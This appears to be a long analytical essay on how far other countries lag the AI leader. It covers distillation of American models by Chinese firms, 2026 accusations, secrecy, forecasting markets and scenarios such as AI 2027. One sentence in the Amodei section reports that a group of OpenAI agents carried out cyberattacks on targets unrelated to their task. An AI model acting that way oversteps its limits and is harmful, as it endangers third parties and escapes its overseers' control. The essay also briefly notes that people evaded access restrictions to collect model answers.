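A follower that can query the leader's model can distil it by training a weaker model to imitate its answers, without stealing anything from the leader's servers. The stronger model can also generate practice tasks and grade the weaker one's attempts.

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a typical small project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can train on it many times.

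DeepSeek's own experiments show how much of a model's ability distillation preserves. The company distilled R1 into four smaller Qwen models, which Epoch AI compares on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Size here means the number of weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
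| R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model scores 86 per cent as high as R1 on MATH but less than half as high on the other two tests. MATH is the easiest of the three for these models, so a follower that relied on it would greatly overestimate how much ability it had copied.

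The saving in compute varies just as much. Distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed to match a given score by several times on GPQA and by hundreds of times or more on MATH. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving overall, based on broader comparisons. In one, Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only part of its recipe. In another, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

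Under the lag formula, a threefold saving shortens a follower's wait by ln(3)/ln(*g*) years, which is 12 months if *g* is 3 and just under six if *g* is 10. The second figure may be slightly misleading, because some of the higher estimates of *g* already include distilled models. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would double to 13 or 14 months without the leader's help. That increase of 6.5 to 7 months is in the same range, though it also covers copied methods and cheaper data.

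Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep all of the teacher's abilities. OpenAI's small models, for instance, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting answers from Claude in violation of its terms. It reported over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its queries to the new model within 24 hours. Also in February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that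 DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, a letter to senators cited 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Alibaba did not comment.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically distilling American AI models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said that Beijing tacitly encouraged it but did not direct it. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and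 K3 models.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the charges were groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral and common technique, said American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

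The two sides disagree mainly about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Each side has an interest in the answer it gives. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, which look more effective if China's progress depends on American models. Chinese officials want to show that the controls have failed. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to what a company gained. MiniMax made more than 80 times as many as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek tied for the best open-weight score in October.

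Both accounts could be partly right. Distillation could be the main reason China is seven months behind rather than 14, even if Chinese engineers did most of the work that got their models to that level. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, but that would follow only if distilling were all they did.

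### Keeping the best model in-house

A leader could stop rivals from distilling its best model by not selling it, though they could still distil the older models on sale. If the leader kept each model to itself for a year, a follower seven months behind the best model on sale would be 19 months behind the leader.

Keeping its lead secret would cost a company a lot of money. Suppose it earns $40 billion a year and would lose half of that by selling only older models. The lost $20 billion could have paid for about five 100-megawatt data centres, including their chips. Secrecy would therefore slow the company's growth unless investors or a government replaced the money.

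Competition makes withholding a model even harder. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks. If Anthropic alone had kept such a model off the market for a year, customers could have gone to OpenAI, and followers could have distilled OpenAI's model. Only a government could make every leading company in a country hold back. According to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, and Anthropic disabled public access to both worldwide. But Fable 5 was on sale again by September.

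If the breakthrough is automated AI research, a company might gain more by using its chips to improve its own models than by renting those chips to customers, so it would lose less by keeping the system to itself. If it did, followers would lose access to the leader's outputs just as its progress was speeding up.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in its chip controls. The lower figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of how far China would lag without help. A lead of that size would exclude China from the one-year count but keep it well within the five-year count.

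### From open papers to closed models

In 2020 even the leading companies usually published the design of a large language model and the settings they used to train it. This made their results more credible and helped them hire researchers, who like to work where others can see and check what they do. It also helped followers modestly, and the published settings probably saved anyone copying GPT-3 about 8 per cent of the compute (90 per cent interval 1 to 20 per cent). Companies were already more careful with code, and the developers of five of nine prominent models similar to GPT-3 kept their training code private.

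The leaders have since published much less, for example about GPT-4 and o1. Smaller developers, including EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project, released large models partly because they objected to the leaders' secrecy.

Companies also change their minds about whether to release their models openly. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, and then said it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are now moving towards keeping their best models private, and Moonshot's decision to hold back the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with that.

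An open-weight release undermines secrecy more than a published paper does. Anyone with the weights can study the model's design, train it further and distil it without the developer noticing or cutting off access. The release can also spread abilities the developer took from someone else. If the American agencies are right about Kimi K3, everyone who downloaded it got some of Fable 5's abilities.

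A single release of model weights could therefore change the count more than any theft. If a Chinese company reached superintelligence eight months after an American one and published the weights, between 20 and 35 countries could host enough hardware to run a fairly large number of copies. This assumes the system is no bigger than today's models, in which case 10,000 H100 equivalents would be enough. A company in second place would have a commercial reason to publish, because that would end the leader's monopoly, but its government would have a much stronger reason to forbid it.

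### Could a breakthrough stay hidden?

A leader would find it hard to hide a very large project but easier to hide its success. Satellites can photograph the data centres, suppliers know who buys the chips, and job advertisements show what kinds of engineers a company wants, but none of this reveals what the chips are being used for. Kokotajlo thinks that inspectors could fairly easily learn where chips are and whether they are switched on, but that telling training apart from ordinary use needs more research.

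Silence can also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because they had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. Rivals might similarly suspect a secret project if a company's best researchers stopped attending conferences, or if it stopped releasing better models while its spending kept rising.

Some products reveal more about their method than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders could easily see the idea of a reasoning model by using one, while a subtle improvement in training might leave no visible trace. A leader that used its superintelligence to sell new drugs or win at trading would soon attract attention, so it would have to give up many of the benefits of being first to stay hidden.

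Kokotajlo expects that a company with an exciting breakthrough today would put it into a product within about six months, and worries that the public might not hear about fully automated AI research until about six months after it is achieved. Six months seems a reasonable guess for a private company. A government project could probably stay secret longer, since it would not need customers.

### Whether AI-run research would leak less

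If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know the method. Suppose *n* people know it and each has a probability *ε* of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The probability that it stays secret for *t* months is

P(secret) = (1 − *ε*)^(*nt*).

The table shows the probability of at least one leak for invented values of *ε*. The last row represents the case where a foreign intelligence service concentrates on the few people who know the secret.

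| People who know | Monthly chance each leaks it | Leak within six months | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 11% | 21% | 70% |
| 20 | 1% | 70% | 91% | Over 99% |

Reducing the number of people who know the method from 1,000 to 20 could keep it secret for the first year if nobody targeted them, but probably not for five. If the breakthrough is a short idea that needs little compute, one leak is enough to give it away, and the leaker would not need to take any files. Followers could also find the idea themselves, particularly if they had good AI researchers.

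A method that fills tens of thousands of lines of code is easier to keep secret, because nobody could memorise it and humans might never need to read most of it. But thieves could then target the AIs doing the research, since a copy of their weights and working notes would contain most of what they had learned.

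## Forecasts, scenarios and exercises

The best-known forecasting sites do not seem to have a question on how many countries will reach superintelligence within one or five years of the leader. Their users have predicted where leading laboratories will be, how much compute foreign developers will use and how long takeoff will last. A few writers and executives have given numerical estimates of the American lead, nearly always over China alone.

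The table's two forecasts on training compute come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The others come from Metaculus, a site that scores volunteers' predictions.

| What forecasters had to predict | Date | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier laboratory in a non-democracy before 2026 | 2023 | 43 | 85% | Yes, September 2023 |
| A frontier laboratory in China before 2026 | 2023 to 2024 | 136 | 83% | Yes, May 2024 |
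| An American entity trains a model with 10²⁷ operations before June 2027 | December 2025 | Not stated | 81% | Open |
| A non-American entity does the same | December 2025 | Not stated | 55% | Open |
| Months from "weak" AGI to superintelligence | 2026 | 332 | 32.3 | Open |
| The first AGI comes from a nationalised organisation | Undated | 69 | 12% | Open |
| The US and China join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | 2026 | 22 | 16% | Open |

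### The first follower on Metaculus

Only the first two forecasts have a result. They come from *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) and *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. These two forecasts score 0.02 and 0.03, which is good, but two successes on overlapping questions are little evidence of skill. Metaculus does not date the percentages it displays, and 83 per cent is less impressive if it was forecast in the week before the answer was known.

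The question about non-democracies closed almost nine months before the question about China. China is not a democracy, so a Chinese laboratory that met the definition should have settled both questions at once. Unless the graders applied different standards, another non-democratic country met the definition first.

The first frontier AI laboratory outside the United States was probably in the United Arab Emirates. A commenter on *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important*, a question on the play-money market Manifold, says so and links to a third Metaculus question, on the same subject. Another Manifold question, *If the first non-US frontier AI lab is in Europe*, is consistent with this. Traders gave France a 42 per cent chance of being the location, and Manifold then cancelled the market, presumably because the laboratory was not in Europe.

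By this definition, the first follower was the United Arab Emirates, which hardly anyone would have named. Another commenter thought it absurd that the Emirates might even rank third. Someone replied that a country does not need many top researchers and that the Falcon models' developers were mainly French and Dutch. The definition must have been fairly easy to meet, since Falcon-40B was far weaker than GPT-4, and a low bar makes unexpected followers more likely.

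In *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023), 67 Metaculus users expected six laboratories, which could all be American or be spread across several countries. In a related question, 33 forecasters gave a 45 per cent chance that, before 2030, two or three new laboratories would join the leaders within two years of being founded, and a 41 per cent chance that one or none would. If they are right, a list of today's laboratories will miss some of the leaders of 2030, but the forecast does not indicate that any of the newcomers will be outside the United States.

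### Forecasts that are still open

The forecasts on training compute come closest to predicting whether another country would follow the leader. Assuming that no non-American developer reaches 10²⁷ operations unless an American one does too, the two percentages imply a 68 per cent chance that one follows by June 2027. A run of that size would take about 320,000 H100s three months, which the large site in Malaysia could manage alone. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative set a fixed deadline, so its forecasts don't show whether a follower would be a week behind or more than a year. A developer that matches the leader's compute may also still have a worse model.

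Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gives an estimate of 32.3 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. If takeoff lasted that long, a follower seven months behind would be nearly four-fifths of the way through when the leader finished. Takeoff as defined here is probably shorter, because human-level AI is a higher bar than weak AGI.

Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gives a low probability of nationalisation. This also favours followers, because a company is more likely than a government to sell access to its best system. However, a government could take over the project between AGI and superintelligence.

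Some of these forecasts are out of date. In September 2025, 24 people on Metaculus predicted the gap in training compute in 2030 between the largest model from a non-authoritarian country and the largest from an authoritarian one. Their central estimate was 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the top of their range was 3.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 had already taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Unless China or another authoritarian country had secretly trained a model with 40 times the compute of DeepSeek's R1, the gap in 2025 was already above the top of the range for 2030. With so few forecasters, old predictions can stay in the average for years.

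### Bets on third place

The Manifold question about the most important country after the United States and China had 184 traders in October 2025. They gave Britain a 32 per cent chance, France 28, Israel 9, the United Arab Emirates and Japan 6 each, and India 3. Countries not listed separately had a combined 10 per cent. In May, France led Britain by 31 per cent to 30.

The traders gave South Korea 1.8 per cent, although by Stanford HAI's count it produced more notable models in 2025 than any country except the two leaders. The figure may be low partly because the rules exclude importance that comes from making chips. Even so, these traders would clearly be surprised if South Korea reached superintelligence.

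Britain's share depends heavily on DeepMind. One commenter doubted that Britain still "has" the laboratory and expected the United States to block any attempt to nationalise it. If the commenter is right, many of the traders who chose Britain bet on a country that might never control a superintelligence by the strict definition. The market also pays out on importance, as judged by consensus, so a country could win by using AI widely or regulating it.

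The odds are more widely spread in a smaller Manifold market, *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, which resolves to the first country or bloc whose economy grows at an annual rate of over 30 per cent for at least one quarter because of AI. Its 24 traders gave the United States 38 per cent, China 22 and everyone else 40, including 6 for Singapore. The wider spread probably has more to do with the growth criterion than with technology, because one new industry can make a small economy grow very fast, as oil did in Guyana. Singapore could reach 30 per cent with a superintelligence that it rented.

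### How the wording spoils a forecast

The prediction market *Will China or the US announce AGI* resolves to yes if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030. Its price of 60 per cent, set by three traders, is therefore not a forecast of which country will be first, though the title seems to suggest that.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has been achieved* (2025) uses much more careful criteria. The declaration had to come from an official source, use the term AGI and claim the achievement for the official's own country. But governments have political reasons to declare AGI early or to keep quiet about it, so these criteria would have excluded a country that succeeded in secret and included one that exaggerated.

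Even a clear prediction can be hard to grade. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* includes the prediction that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of web pages built by AI but only third on the Artificial Analysis index. A grader could call the prediction correct or wrong depending on which ranking they used.

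Expert panels have similar problems. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers AI-driven research, company valuations and data centres, all of which affect how long a lead would last. But the panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress required participants to predict what share of the panel would pick each scenario in December 2030, as a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed. An expert who was sure that progress would be rapid, but expected only 60 per cent of the panel to agree, should have answered 60. A reader who took that as the expert's own probability of rapid progress would badly underestimate the expert's confidence.

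### AI 2027

Scenarios give more detail about the lag than any of these forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that leads other companies by three to nine months. By mid-2026 in the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its best company, DeepCent, is roughly six months behind.

In the story, the Chinese government then starts to pool its companies' researchers and chips. Nearly half of the country's AI compute goes to one project, with a new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. OpenBrain's security is too weak to stop a capable state, and stealing the weights of its Agent-1 model would speed up Chinese research by almost 50 per cent. China later steals a stronger model, and no third country comes close to the United States or China.

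The scenario's dated and numerical predictions up to mid-2026 can now be checked, although the story as a whole cannot be scored. Its assumption about China's lag was good. CAISI put GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, six months behind, and Epoch AI puts China's share of compute at about 10 per cent. The American race was closer than the scenario suggested, since OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks. Beijing also did not seem to be running a crash programme like the one it starts in the scenario in 2026.

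If it did happen, pooling could nearly halve a government's lag without any new chips, provided that its companies' chips can work together. Suppose the leading American company has 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and the best Chinese company has 2 per cent. With a combined yearly gain, *gh*, of 50 from better methods and more chips, the lag formula gives a wait of seven months. If pooling raises the Chinese project's share to 6 per cent, the wait falls to less than four months.

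Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, assumed a longer lag in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. He argued that China plans to catch up in chips over about ten years, and that smuggling and copying will meanwhile keep its models one to two years behind instead of four to five. Together, smuggling and copying would then shorten the gap by about three years, far more than the six or seven months that ChinaTalk estimates for copying.

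The measured lag of six to nine months in late 2026 is shorter than Alexander's range. His essay argues that safety rules would only slightly reduce the United States' lead, which is easier to argue if the lead is long. He also suggests that a China one or two years behind might still come out ahead if its weaker AI already ran drones and tens of thousands of humanoid robots while America's better AI was confined to data centres. A count of countries would not capture this possibility. It is less plausible for superintelligence, which could presumably help its owner catch up in manufacturing.

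### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published two scenarios in May 2026. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops distillation, and has a commanding lead by 2028. In the other, it does neither, and China is close to the frontier or even past it.

The lag formula shows how much policy would have to change for the first scenario to happen. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States 11 times China's compute, and it hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Together these imply a *gh* of between about 3 and 11. Alexander's figures imply nearly the same range. If *gh* is about 52 today, closing the loopholes would have to reduce China's yearly gain by around four-fifths or more. If it is nearer the low estimate of 8, the reduction needed would be much smaller.

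Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. It describes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as suppliers of chips and equipment. Neither scenario includes a third country that builds its own system. That seems reasonable for 2028 if the breakthrough comes from scale, but less so if superintelligence comes from a new idea, which Anthropic does not expect. Its paper treats better algorithms as a product of compute, which rules out a small laboratory succeeding with a method that needs little of it.

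### Amodei's essay and its critics

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, calling on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments eventually seek agreement with authoritarian states.

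Under this plan, American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because Chinese projects would take risks that American ones avoid and might use AI to dominate democracies militarily. He wanted to increase the American lead by restricting chips and distillation. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his prediction that such measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

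In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also proposed that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and China did not wait, two 90-day waits would erase a six-month lead. But China would also slow down somewhat, because its developers learn from American models.

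Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger without demonstrating it. A country might lead in mathematics but trail in cyberdefence or robotics, and its lead might disappear with the next release. Drones need factories, minerals and trained soldiers as well as AI. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese government.

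The first objection is strong for the AI of 2026 but weaker for superintelligence, because a country's lead in superintelligence would not be confined to a few fields. The point about control applies at least as well to superintelligence. Bauschard also warns that a large American lead could provoke China to attack Taiwan or disrupt American projects before the lead became permanent. If China did either, the policy meant to keep it out of the one-year count could postpone superintelligence for everyone.

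Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Chip controls and limits on distillation would also hold back some of its cheapest rivals. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about Amodei's claim that the policies would work. It does not make his estimate of the lead wrong, and that estimate is close to independent ones.

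Governments have stakes too. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that President Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and that China's Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If the United States were the only country to pass and obey such a law, the first country to reach superintelligence would be a different one.

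### What an exercise could add

In a tabletop exercise or wargame, people play governments and companies and respond to events. The organisers have to choose the lag before play begins, so the outcome is not evidence of what the lag will be. An exercise can show what people choose to do where a scenario's author would have made up the choice, such as whether the American team bombs a Chinese data centre or gives an ally a copy of the weights. CNAS advises the United States to rehearse stopping a Chinese project, which is a reason to run an exercise.

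Players know that nobody will die, so they may be bolder than real officials, and a single game shows only one possible outcome. If the organisers create only an American and a Chinese team, nobody is there to seize the data centre in Abu Dhabi or bargain with South Korea's memory chips. To learn about unexpected countries, the organisers would have to give those countries players who have their own goals and can keep secrets from the American and Chinese teams.

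### Why two countries get most of the attention

The United States and China have the best models and most of the chips, so some of this attention is deserved. Some of it comes from people who benefit from a two-sided contest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of such a contest and notes the defence contracts they won, including up to $10 billion for Palantir. The belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently also influenced American chip controls. Participants at a 2025 conference criticised the "AGI race" for its unclear timelines, measures and ideas of victory, according to Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025).

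The focus on the United States and China then affects what evidence is collected. Forecasting questions group other countries under "non-US" or "other", and government testers compare Chinese models with American ones. The long lists of suspected nuclear states named too many countries, but forecasters who corrected for that error by listing only two could easily miss a third.

oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian foreign-policy institute, defends the narrow view. It argues that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI, however much it spends. That is probably true, but it is a stricter test than a follower has to pass, and even the United States cannot make advanced chips alone. A country that has already bought its chips can run a superintelligence on them for several years, even if nobody will sell it any more.
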